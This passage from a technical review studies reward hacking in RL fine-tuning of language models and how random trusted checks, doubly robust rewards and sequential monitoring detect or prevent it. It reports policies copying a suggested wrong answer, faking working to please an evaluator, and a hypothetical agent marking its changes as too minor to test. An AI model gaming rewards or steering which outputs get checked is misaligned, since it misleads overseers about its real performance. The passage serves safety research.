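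Wang's conditions for the result are that outputs are chosen for checking at random and independently of the outcome, and that the proxy has not trained on the check that corrects it. If the proxy had memorized the new label, it would give f = Y on that output and the correction would vanish, even though the proxy might be just as wrong about similar unchecked outputs. Wang also notes that the result covers the reward and the simplest policy-gradient update. PPO's clipping and repeated passes over the same data introduce their own biases, even when every reward is exact.

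Developers can also check some kinds of output more often than others. The average stays correct if every output has some chance of being checked and they divide each correction by that chance. For a fixed number of checks, the noise is lowest when an output's chance of being checked is proportional to the proxy's typical error on that kind of output. If the proxy is typically off by 0.6 on one kind and by 0.1 on another, the first kind should get six times as many checks per output.

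### A classmate's wrong answers

Wang tested these formulas on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using arithmetic expressions of one to three operations. Each prompt also said that a classmate had suggested a particular answer, which was right 30% of the time. The trusted check was a program that compared the final integer with the correct one.

Half of the proxy was an artificial bonus for giving the classmate's answer. The other half came from a probe, a simple classifier that read the internal activations of a frozen copy of the starting model and estimated the chance that a response was correct. Wang fitted and validated the probe on 4,096 checked responses from that model. Given one correct and one incorrect response, it scored the correct one higher 88.7% of the time.

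Each run had 200 updates with 128 responses each, or 25,600 in total. Training compared every response's reward with the average for the other seven responses to the same prompt. Wang ran each setting three times and measured accuracy every 25 updates on 512 held-out responses.

| Reward | Check rate | Checks during training | Final accuracy | Average accuracy over the run | Final answers that match the suggestion |
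|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 0 | 31.8% | 40.6% | 99.7% |
| Proxy only, ten times the KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 42.2% |
| Substitution | 5% | 1,242 | 32.0% | 42.3% | 99.3% |
| Substitution | 20% | 5,145 | 44.8% | 63.7% | 85.3% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 5% | 1,288 | 97.5% | 90.1% | 31.7% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 20% | 5,060 | 96.9% | 93.6% | 31.8% |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 1,263 | 96.5% | 93.8% | 32.2% |
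| Doubly robust, recalibrated | 5% | 1,288 | 98.1% | 94.9% | 31.4% |
| Doubly robust, recalibrated | 20% | 5,224 | 98.3% | 95.8% | 31.8% |
| Every response checked | 100% | 25,600 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 31.5% |

With the proxy alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%, barely better than always copying. In two of the three runs, the best checkpoint was the untrained model. The average proxy score ended at 0.959. Since nearly every answer earned the copying bonus, the probe must have scored these responses about 0.92 on average, although fewer than a third were right. The policy was therefore exploiting the learned half of the proxy as well as the copying bonus.

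The threshold formula explains why substitution failed. On a problem where the classmate is wrong, copying gains 0.5 if nobody checks, assuming the probe scores both answers alike, and loses 1 if someone checks. The threshold is therefore 0.5/1.5, or one third, and both of Wang's check rates were below it. The threshold is higher on problems the model often gets wrong, because copying then loses less. The experiment supports the prediction that substitution fails below the threshold, but Wang did not test whether it works at a rate above one third.

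The recalibrated version adjusts the proxy as checks come in. It groups responses by number of operations and proxy score, then averages the proxy's score with the results of earlier checks in the same group, counting the proxy's score as four checks. If the proxy gives a response 0.95 and 16 earlier checks averaged 0.3, the new estimate is (4 × 0.95 + 16 × 0.3)/20, or 0.43. This version also directs more checks to the groups where the estimate has been least accurate. A version that only redirected checks ended at 98.2% with a 5% check rate, so recalibration made no visible difference to the final result.

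### The proxy saved time, not honesty

At a check rate of 5%, training on checked responses alone reached 97.5% accuracy. The best doubly robust versions ended less than a percentage point higher, which is within the variation between runs. So the trusted checks were enough to prevent exploitation, and the proxy added little accuracy.

The proxy did make learning faster. Average accuracy over the run was 94.9% with the recalibrated doubly robust return and 90.1% with checked responses alone, and every run with the proxy beat every run without it. With checked responses alone, the policy has little to learn from. As in the shaping example, most groups of eight contain no checked response at a 5% check rate, and inverse-probability weighting then gives all eight a reward of 0. A checked wrong answer also earns 0, the same as an unchecked one, so the policy learns only when a check finds a correct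 answer. With the doubly robust return, the policy can learn from every group because the proxy scores every response.

But the proxy also needed the 4,096 checked responses that Wang used to build the probe. With those included, the recalibrated run at 5% used 5,384 checks, equal to 21% of its training responses. Inverse-probability weighting at 20% used 5,060 and averaged 93.6%. For about the same number of checks, the proxy raised average accuracy by 1.3 points and final accuracy by 1.2. A developer with only 1,300 checks available could not have built this proxy and would have done well without one. The proxy compares better if it already exists, for example because developers can use a general-purpose model as a judge.

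By themselves, the 4,096 checks did nothing to prevent exploitation. They covered only the starting model's responses, and the proxy-only run used the same probe.

It is also unclear whether correcting the reward works better than retraining the proxy on the same checks. In the corridor and grid tasks, Wang included a learner rewarded by the predictions of a network that kept training on newly checked outcomes. Such predictions can be biased in ways that a policy can exploit, so Wang predicted that the doubly robust return would do better. The difference was not significant in any of the seven tasks.

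A few checks can also help developers choose among saved versions of the policy. When the nine checkpoints of each arithmetic run were ranked by proxy score alone, the top-ranked one was on average 12.9 percentage points less accurate than the best. Spreading 64 checks evenly over the checkpoints and ranking them by a doubly robust estimate of accuracy reduced the gap to 2.8 points. Concentrating the checks on the leading candidates did slightly worse.

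### Known answers for one problem in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that far fewer checks were enough in another setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. An evaluator model read each solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log of the probability that the evaluator gave to answering yes. In the main experiments, the evaluator was the current policy itself.

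Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as with known answers. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic, and the model would claim, for example, that its answer was "the only logical conclusion". One problem was to find how much more food a customer had to order to reach an $18 minimum, with $15 ordered so far. The model gave the answer as 12 before doing any working, then wrote that the order came to $18 and that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

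Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. This is stronger evidence of a shared blind spot than a failed majority vote would be, because one very low probability can sharply reduce an average of logarithms. If three evaluators put the chance of a correct answer at 0.99 and the fourth at 0.001, the average is −1.7, far below the −0.1 that an honest solution would get if all four gave it 0.9. The exploit could therefore succeed only if none of the four put the chance of a correct answer near zero.

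Adding the correct answer to the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the problems worked better. Accuracy remained stable when this share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. The policy never saw these answers, so it could not tell which problems were checked. This matters for any such scheme, because a policy that could tell would only need to be honest on the checked problems. Each problem also appeared only once in training, which kept the policy from memorizing which ones were checked.

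### Why 1% may have been enough

This method is a form of substitution. For most problems, the reward is the evaluator's ordinary judgement, and for the rest, it is the evaluator's judgement when it can see the answer. Substitution failed in Wang's experiment at 5% and even at 20%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. Another possible explanation, based on the threshold formula, depends on the logarithm.

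The logarithm of a probability is never above 0 but has no lower limit. Suppose that without the known answer, the evaluator gives an honest, correct solution a 0.90 chance of being right and an exploit 0.99. The exploit gains log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095. Suppose that with the known answer, the evaluator gives the correct solution 0.99 and the exploit 0.0001. The exploit then loses log(0.99/0.0001), or about 9.2. The threshold is 0.095/(0.095 + 9.2), or about 1%. If the reward were the probability itself, the gain would be 0.09, the loss about 0.99 and the threshold about 8%.

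These probabilities are invented because Rentschler and Roberts did not report the real ones, and the result is sensitive to them. If the evaluator gave honest solutions only a 0.5 chance of being right, the threshold would be about 7%, and checks on 1% of problems should not have been enough. Longer training might also have caused a collapse at 1%, which would be consistent with the slight decline they observed. Repeating the run with the probability itself as the reward, or with a floor on the logarithm, would test the explanation.

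### Dividing by the spread within a group

The explanation also depends on how the update normalizes rewards. Rentschler and Roberts only subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward. Standard GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes a large penalty count no more than a small gain.

Suppose one response in a group of n is an exploit and the others all earn the same reward. After the division, the exploit's score is √(n − 1) if it earned more than the others and −√(n − 1) if it earned less, however large the difference was. Rentschler and Roberts used groups of six, so the score would be 2.24 or −2.24. A loss of 9.2 on a checked problem would then count as much as a gain of 0.095 on an unchecked one. The exploit's average score would be positive unless at least half of the problems were checked.

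The same division would undo the doubly robust return. In the toy case with groups of eight, one exploit is grouped with seven answers that each get a reward of 0.8. If the exploit is unchecked, its reward is 1.0 and its score after the division is 2.65. If it is checked, its reward is −15 and its score is −2.65. At a check rate of 5%, its average score is about +2.4, so training would favour the exploit even though its average reward before the division was correct.

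Inverse-probability weighting would have a different problem, because the only checked response in a group would score 2.65 whether its reward was 16 for an honest answer or 4 for an exploit. The two can be distinguished only in groups with at least two checked responses, which make up 6% of groups at a 5% check rate. The problem disappears when the reward for a wrong answer is exactly 0, as in Wang's arithmetic task, because a checked exploit then gets no reward.

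These calculations are for simple groups, and nobody has tested them directly. They suggest that developers who use weighted checks should not divide by each group's standard deviation, and Wang's training did not. Clipping large rewards, a common way to stabilize training, would weaken the corrections in the same way.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used standard GRPO, including the division. The proxy was a majority vote, which gave a response 1 if it matched the policy's most common answer to the problem and 0 otherwise. Training on the vote alone collapsed. The researchers then replaced the vote with the true answer for a limited number of problems, but training still collapsed when they chose those problems at random.

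The collapse is consistent with the calculation, but it doesn't show that the division caused it. On a problem where the majority is wrong, joining the majority gains 1 when there is no check and loses 1 when there is, so the threshold is 50% even without the division.

Training did not collapse when the trusted checks went to the problems where the true answer would change the update most. Suppose five of eight responses give the wrong answer 12 and the other three give the right answer 15. Correcting the label from 12 to 15 reverses the sign of every response's score, which is the largest change possible. If all eight answers are wrong, the correct label only removes the update. A label is therefore most useful when the policy sometimes gives the right answer but usually gives another one.

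Finding these problems requires the true answers, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which problems they were. Their method obtained labels for 20% of problems, kept the majority vote where it looked reliable, and left the rest out of training. Across several models, its results were better than those of majority voting alone and much closer to those of training with every label. Leaving out doubtful problems may be as important as labelling others, since excluding all the wrong votes also stabilized training.

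### Earlier work on rewards that cost something to observe

Theoretical work on penalties for observing rewards predates these experiments. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented in 2016), Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions and takes a fixed penalty each time it chooses to see the reward. Unseen rewards still count towards its total. They compared this agent with an ordinary one, which sees every reward without penalty.

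Suppose two actions differ in average reward by Δ. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. The ordinary agent loses at most Δ on each observation, so it loses about 1/Δ in total while learning. An agent that also gives up a fixed amount of reward for each observation loses about 1/Δ². An agent that never learns which action is better can lose up to Δ on each of n steps. The worst case is the gap at which learning and not learning lose about the same amount of reward. This gap is about n^(−1/2) for the ordinary agent, with a total loss of order n^(1/2), and about n^(−1/3) for the agent that gives up reward to observe, with a total loss of order n^(2/3).

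Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 10,000 paid observations, or 1% of steps, and a billion steps would take about a million, or 0.1%. So even in this very simple problem, no fixed percentage is right, because the share needed falls as the run gets longer.

Krueger and colleagues also show that the agent should make all its observations at the beginning. If an observation isn't worth making now, it will be worth even less later, when fewer steps remain to benefit from it. That argument assumes a fixed, known list of actions. A language model keeps producing new kinds of output as it trains, and an exploit may first appear long after early checks have ended, so spreading the checks over the whole run is safer.

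*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) treats the decision to accept a penalty in order to see the reward as a planning problem in which the agent's uncertainty is part of the state. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the problem. A separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. In the paper's example, a household robot gets feedback only when its owner is home or the sensors are working. If it spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. Parisi and colleagues specify that the robot should not interpret missing feedback as meaning that all behaviour is equally good, or learn to avoid the owner or damage the sensors.

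Drawing checks at random avoids the last problem only if the policy can't influence the draw. Suppose a coding agent could mark a change as too minor to test, and the developers never tested changes marked this way. Those changes would have no chance of being checked, so neither weighted formula could correct their reward.

A standard way to explore is optimism, in which the agent assumes that anything untried is good until it learns otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows how this fails when rewards are hidden. In its example, an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one farther away, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The agent avoids the button because it already knows about the penalty, so it never learns the value of either coin. Both keep the same optimistic value, and it always takes the nearer one. To find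 out that the other coin is better, the agent has to press the button despite the penalty.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) proved the first bound for this setting on performance after a finite amount of experience. Where some rewards can never be observed, its agent converges to the policy with the best worst case. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) moved from small tables of states to function approximation, which lets an agent use monitored states to estimate rewards in unmonitored ones. These estimates are a learned proxy, with the same potential for error as other learned rewards.

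### Why the percentages don't transfer

Neither Wang's 5% nor the 1% of Rentschler and Roberts is a safe default for other tasks. With substitution, the required rate depends on how much an exploit gains and loses, and it ranged from about 1% to 80% in the examples above. With weighted checks, any positive rate makes the reward correct on average, but the policy needs enough checks to learn from. Wang's runs at 5% had about 1,300 checks, while the same rate in a run of 2,000 responses would give only 100.

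The models were also small, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and Wang's results come from three runs per setting. Checks on the arithmetic task were exact, and the model could already solve most of the problems before training. On a harder task, where correct answers are rare at first, a model trained with few checks would have much less to learn from.

Above all, the exploits were easy to find. Copying the classmate takes no skill, and 70% of prompts contained a wrong suggestion to copy, so random checks often caught the policy copying once it began. If an exploit instead made up 0.1% of outputs, checking 5% of 25,600 responses would catch about one example, with a 28% chance of catching none. Until a check catches the exploit, the doubly robust return rewards it exactly as the proxy does.

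## How many checks it takes to notice exploitation

Developers can also keep the checks out of the reward and use them only to measure the policy, so they can stop the run if something goes wrong. The number of checks they need depends on whether they are looking for a single exploit or a fall in average quality.

### Finding one exploit

If a share q of outputs are exploits, n random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when n = log 0.05 / log(1 − q), or roughly 3/q.

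| Share of exploits | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Outputs produced by then at a 5% check rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 10% | 29 | 580 |

After n random checks without an exploit, developers can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than about 3/n of outputs. So even after 100 clean checks, almost 3% of outputs could be exploits. Developers can find one sooner by checking the outputs most likely to be exploits.

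These numbers hold only if the checker recognizes an exploit on sight. That is a reasonable assumption for a clinical note with an invented blood pressure. A wrong answer to a maths problem is harder to classify, because it may be an ordinary mistake that the proxy happened to score highly.

### Finding a fall in average quality

When exploits look like ordinary mistakes, developers have to compare averages. Suppose each check returns right or wrong, and accuracy falls from 0.80 at one checkpoint to 0.70 at a later one. With n checks on each, the variance of the measured difference is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n, or 0.37/n. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a fall if the measured difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To be detected 80% of the time, the real fall has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold, or about 2.49 standard errors in total. Solving 0.10 = 2.49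 × √(0.37/n) gives 229 checks per checkpoint.

With 100 checks per checkpoint, the number Ye and Benton used for monitoring, the same test would detect this fall only about half the time. Detecting smaller falls takes far more checks per checkpoint, 860 for a fall to 0.75 and about 20,000 for a fall to 0.79. Developers who already know the earlier accuracy precisely need only about 110 checks on the later checkpoint to detect a fall to 0.70.

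Recognizing individual exploits reduces the number of checks needed much further. If outputs that are always wrong caused the whole fall from 0.80 to 0.70, they would make up 12.5% of all outputs, and 23 checks would probably find one. So it is worth asking checkers to describe what is wrong with an output as well as score it.

### Looking more than once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, so developers who run 20 independent tests on a healthy policy have a 64% chance of at least one. They can divide the 5% by the number of tests, but they have to fix that number in advance, and with 20 tests each checkpoint needs 493 checks instead of 229.

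*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared a judge model's scores with human labels, running a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new observation, without correcting for the repeated testing. The test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

A correction based on betting lets developers look at the results any number of times. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each check, multiplies the stake by 0.875 if the output is right and by 1.5 if it is wrong. While accuracy is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Developers can look at the stake after every check and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. By a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

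If accuracy is really 70%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by 0.7 log 0.875 + 0.3 log 1.5, or about 0.028, per check. It reaches log 20 after roughly 110 checks, about as many as a single test against a known 80% would need.

The bet takes longer to detect a fall in accuracy if the fall comes late. At 80% accuracy the stake usually shrinks, because its average stays at 1 only through rare runs of luck. After 500 checks at 80% accuracy, the stake would typically need about 460 more at 70% just to return to 1. Li chooses each bet based on earlier results, so bets can stay small while nothing seems wrong.

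A confidence sequence comes from running bets like these against every possible accuracy at once. After each check, it contains all the values for which the stake in the bet against them has never reached 20, and the true value stays inside throughout with 95% probability. The range is wider than one calculated only once, because people can look at it after any check. In Wang's simulations of a policy with an 82% success rate, the lower end was about 0.031 below the true value after 2,000 checks. A bound calculated only after the last check would be about 0.014 below it.

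### Damage before the alarm

The check rate determines how much exploitation happens before the alarm. In the next table, each training update uses 128 responses, as in Wang's arithmetic runs, and 10% of them are exploits.

| Check rate | Updates for a 95% chance of finding an exploit | Updates to collect 229 checks | Average number of exploits up to the first one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 179 | 100 |
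| 5% | 5 | 36 | 20 |
| 20% | 2 | 9 | 5 |

The numbers in the last column don't depend on how common exploits are. A random check catches each exploit with probability ρ, so on average 1/ρ exploits occur up to and including the first one found. An exploit that spreads faster does harm at a higher rate but is also found sooner.

This applies only to exploits that checkers recognize. If developers instead have to wait for a measurable fall in accuracy, at a 5% check rate that takes 36 updates, almost a fifth of a 200-update run, and all of them may reward the exploit. Each further update while developers wait for an expert's judgement produces about 13 more exploits.

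Li measured this trade-off for a deployed product rather than a training run. A cheap judge scored every item, and a strong judge, taken as the trusted reference, scored a sample. Each call to the cheap judge was priced at an eighth of a call to the strong one. When the strong judge scored every item, the monitor took a median of 327 steps to detect a fall in quality confined to one topic. Using the strong judge on a fixed 30% of items cut the total cost to 43% of the cost of using it on all of them, but the monitor missed the fall in 28% of runs.

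Another design used few strong judgements at first and more as the stake approached the alarm threshold. This reduced the price to between 21% and 28%, but detection took longer. On the faintest falls, it did no better than a fixed check rate at the same price. Triggers based on the cheap judge's scores did worse, because those scores did not reflect the fall. One trigger led to checks on most items, and another never increased the check rate. The scores of a proxy under exploitation miss the fall in the same way, so developers should not rely on them to decide when to check more.

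Li also ran a separate bet for each topic and grading criterion. When the topics were pooled, the monitor never detected a mild fall at strong-judge rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, because pooling dilutes a fall in one topic. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70 on one of ten equally common topics, the overall average falls only to 0.79, which by the arithmetic above takes about 20,000 checks per checkpoint to detect. Testing each topic separately, with the 5% false-alarm rate divided by ten, takes about 4,330 checks in total.

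### Stretching the checks with a proxy

Developers can reduce the number of checks they need by also using the proxy's scores on unchecked outputs. In prediction-powered inference, they average the proxy's score over all outputs, then add the average of check minus proxy on the checked ones. Suppose the proxy averages 0.90 over 10,000 outputs and 0.91 on the 200 that are checked, while the checks average 0.79. The estimate is 0.90 + (0.79 − 0.91) = 0.78. The algebra is the same as for the doubly robust return, and again, the proxy must not have been trained on the checks used to correct it.

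If Y is the trusted score and f is the proxy score, the estimate from n checks and N other outputs has variance Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n. Developers can lower this variance by multiplying f by a weight λ in both parts of the estimate. When N is very large, the best λ is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), and the variance becomes Var(Y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between Y and f. The proxy therefore reduces the number of checks needed for the same variance by a factor of 1/(1 − r²).

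| Correlation r | Saving | Checks per checkpoint instead of 229 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 172 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 117 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 44 |

The saving is smaller when there are fewer proxy scores. With only four unchecked outputs for every checked one, it is a factor of 1.6 at r = 0.7.

The reduction in checks also depends on the weight given to the judge's scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance for yes-or-no scores at a weight of 1. The checks contribute the rate at which judge and check disagree, minus the square of the judge's bias, all divided by the number of checks, n. Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time, and an unbiased judge disagrees with the check on 16% of outputs. The checks then contribute 0.16/n, which is exactly the variance without a judge, so the judge doesn't reduce the number of checks needed.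 The best weight cuts that number by a factor of 1.3.

### At most twice the data

The saving can be large only if r is high. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted checks needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − r²). They also proved that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the trusted check at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model gets its task right. In that case, even unlimited proxy scores help no more than doubling the number of trusted checks would.

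Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 tasks, and the judge agrees with the check on 90. The saving is largest if the judge catches all ten mistakes and wrongly rejects ten correct answers. Then r² is 0.44 and the saving is a factor of 1.8. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that accepts 90% of answers at random agrees with the check 82% of the time and has no bias, but its r is zero, so it saves nothing.

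In tests on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the possible saving from yes-or-no judgements stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers increased the saving somewhat, to slightly more than two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

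The bound assumes that developers choose outputs uniformly at random and don't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt. It also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to ten. In many training runs, though, the proxy starts as a copy of the policy, so a factor of two is a sensible upper limit to plan for unless judging is easier than doing the task.

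Dorner and colleagues also show why the proxy's average can't be used without checks. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and every model it evaluates is right wherever the judge is right. More accurate models then disagree with more of the judge's wrong answers, so the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. A falling proxy score can therefore mean the policy has improved.

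*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses judge predictions to rank models with fewer human comparisons at the same precision. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. Reliable limits on those rates would add information that the factor-of-two bound doesn't take into account. But exploitation raises the false-positive rate, so limits measured before training may no longer hold once exploitation begins.

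### The correlation falls when exploitation begins

The correlation, r, has the same problem. Suppose a policy gets 80 of every 100 answers right, and the proxy also accepts 80, of which 2 are wrong. Then r is 0.875, and the proxy reduces the number of checks needed by a factor of 4.3. Now suppose one output in eight becomes an exploit that is always wrong and that the proxy always accepts. Accuracy falls to 70%, r falls to 0.60, and the reduction falls to a factor of 1.6.

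Developers who planned for the original correlation would collect 54 checks per checkpoint, but they would need 106 to notice the fall 80% of the time. With 54, they would notice it only about 55% of the time. The estimate remains correct on average because the checks come from the current policy's outputs, but it becomes noisier as exploitation begins.

Ye and Benton observed this decline in their experiments, though they used a slightly different measure from r, the correlation between proxy and expert scores among responses to the same prompt. It fell during training, and tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. For instance, the scores of the proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores stopped correlating with the expert's again within a few hundred steps of each retraining.

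The expert's average score can fall even while the proxy and expert scores are still positively correlated. In theory, if a small update makes each response more likely in proportion to how far its proxy score is above average, the expert's average score changes in proportion to the covariance of the two scores, so a positive correlation should mean improvement. But Ye and Benton found that estimates based on this covariance nearly always predicted improvement, even while the expert's score was falling. They suggest that incoherent, invented or overlong outputs can make quality collapse too suddenly for the estimate to capture. Measuring the correlation cleanly also took about 1,000 expert judgements, far more than measuring a large fall in the expert's average score.

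### Choosing a checkpoint and certifying it

After an alarm, developers have to decide which checkpoint to go back to, and a small number of checks can be enough. In Wang's arithmetic runs, with 64 checks divided evenly among nine checkpoints, the chosen checkpoint averaged 2.8 percentage points below the best, compared with 12.9 when using the proxy score alone. The table also includes larger budgets and the results without the proxy.

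| Total checks | Shortfall with checks alone | Shortfall with checks and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 128 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Sixty-four checks are only seven per checkpoint, which is far too few to measure any one policy well but enough to avoid most of the badly exploited ones, which could be 50 points worse. The proxy helps only while checks are scarce. Wang gave it a weight of 1, which probably added noise for policies that were right almost every time, since they have little variance to remove. A smaller weight might have kept the benefit.

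The checks used to choose a checkpoint can't also show how good it is. If all nine checkpoints were 80% accurate, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them got seven out of seven right. Developers need new checks on the chosen policy after they stop changing it.

Wang ran each of the 560 frozen policies trained on corridor and grid tasks for 2,000 new episodes, all with trusted checks, and used a confidence sequence to compute a lower bound on each policy's value. Subtracting that bound from the best possible value gives a certificate, a limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best. The bound was valid in 551 of the 560 runs, or 98.4%, against the 95% it was designed for. Some runs shared the same episodes and reached the same policy, and counting those once leaves 399 valid bounds out of 404. In 220 follow-up runs, Wang checked the bound after every episode, and it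 held throughout in 218.

The certificates also clearly separated good policies from bad ones. The learner with step checks had certified shortfalls of 0.03 to 0.10, while learners that never learned to use the cues had 0.30 to 0.37. But Wang could calculate the best possible value because the tasks were artificial. On most real tasks, developers would get only a lower bound on the policy's average value. A policy that averages at least 0.79 could still have a serious exploit in 1% of its outputs, and ruling that out takes about 300 checks that find none.

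Certification raised the total price of training in those tasks by only 3% to 7%. The increase would be larger for a policy trained with few checks. For example, the 5% arithmetic runs used about 1,300 checks in training, so a 2,000-check certificate would require more checks than the training did.

### Noticing and preventing

An alarm only lets developers return to a policy they already have. In Wang's proxy-only runs, accuracy peaked at 82% on average, so even with a perfect alarm, developers could not have recovered anything better. Correctly weighted checks on 5% of responses produced policies that were about 98% accurate.

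Preventing exploitation took about 1,300 checks, while choosing a reasonable checkpoint takes 64. If checks are too scarce or too slow to train on, noticing exploitation and stopping may be the only option. How much this helps depends on how much the policy learns before exploitation begins. Ye and Benton stopped in time with an unmodified proxy and recovered 39% of the possible gain on research plans, but only 8% on short stories.

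When there are enough checks to train on, developers can also use them to notice exploitation. Each result describes the policy that wrote the output, so developers can record it before using it in the next update. At a 5% check rate, 25 of Wang's updates would supply about 160 checks. Comparing one such batch with the next would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to about 68%. If some outputs are more likely to be checked than others, the average of the recorded results needs the same weights as the reward.

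## When the trusted check can be wrong

Even trusted checks that people make carefully contain mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reviewed 600 examples from a widely used dataset of questions paired with database queries and had to correct 372 of them. Some mistakes only make each check less informative, while others train the policy to produce more of the same mistakes.

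### Random errors

Suppose a check returns right or wrong, and each result flips with a known probability η, regardless of the output. A right output then passes with probability 1 − η and a wrong one with probability η, so the gap between their pass probabilities shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2η. The noise in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so compensating for the smaller gap takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

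| Flip probability η | Remaining signal | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.23 times as many |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.78 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The factor is accurate when about half of the outputs are right. Otherwise, flips also make the results more variable. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% took 229 error-free checks per checkpoint. With η = 0.1, the measured accuracies are 74% and 66%, and the same test needs about 404 checks, 1.76 times as many.

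Random flips don't change which policy is best, and developers who know the flip rate η can correct for them on average. If η is 0.1 and 74% of outputs pass, the estimated accuracy is (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8, or 80%.

When false positives (wrong outputs that pass) and false negatives (right outputs that fail) have different rates, the remaining signal is J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed that in a simplified model of GRPO, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. They also flipped rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and its accuracy changed direction where the simplified model predicted.

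The same model predicts that noise with a positive J only delays learning, but when training length is limited, a delay leaves the policy worse at the end. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports Rad's runs at J = 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

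The effect of wrong results also depends on which ones flip together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results of every response to a problem at once. Reversing 20% of these groups lowered the final reward by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though with only 90 validation problems the true losses could be larger. Reversing 10% of individual responses gave a best reward of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing 10% of groups. When a whole group flips, every response's score changes sign, so if a fraction η of groups flip, the average update is exactly 1 − 2η times the clean one. Flipping a single response also changes how the others compare with the group.

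### Wrong answer keys

Errors in an answer key affect training differently from flipped rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Qwen models learned maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, although flipping half of all rewards would leave no signal. This is likely because a wrong key rewards only responses that give the same wrong answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong responses didn't match the wrong label.

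This protection disappears when the key contains the mistakes that the policy tends to make. Zhu and Kang used labels from earlier work that were wrong answers by the same model they were training. Earlier researchers had reported that such labels did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. After they removed these, training on wrong labels alone gave 9% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, and did about as well as rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box. Algorithms designed to correct for random noise did not help.

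Ordinary human mistakes were harmful too. Models trained on the 600 original database examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions.

### Blind spots do not average out

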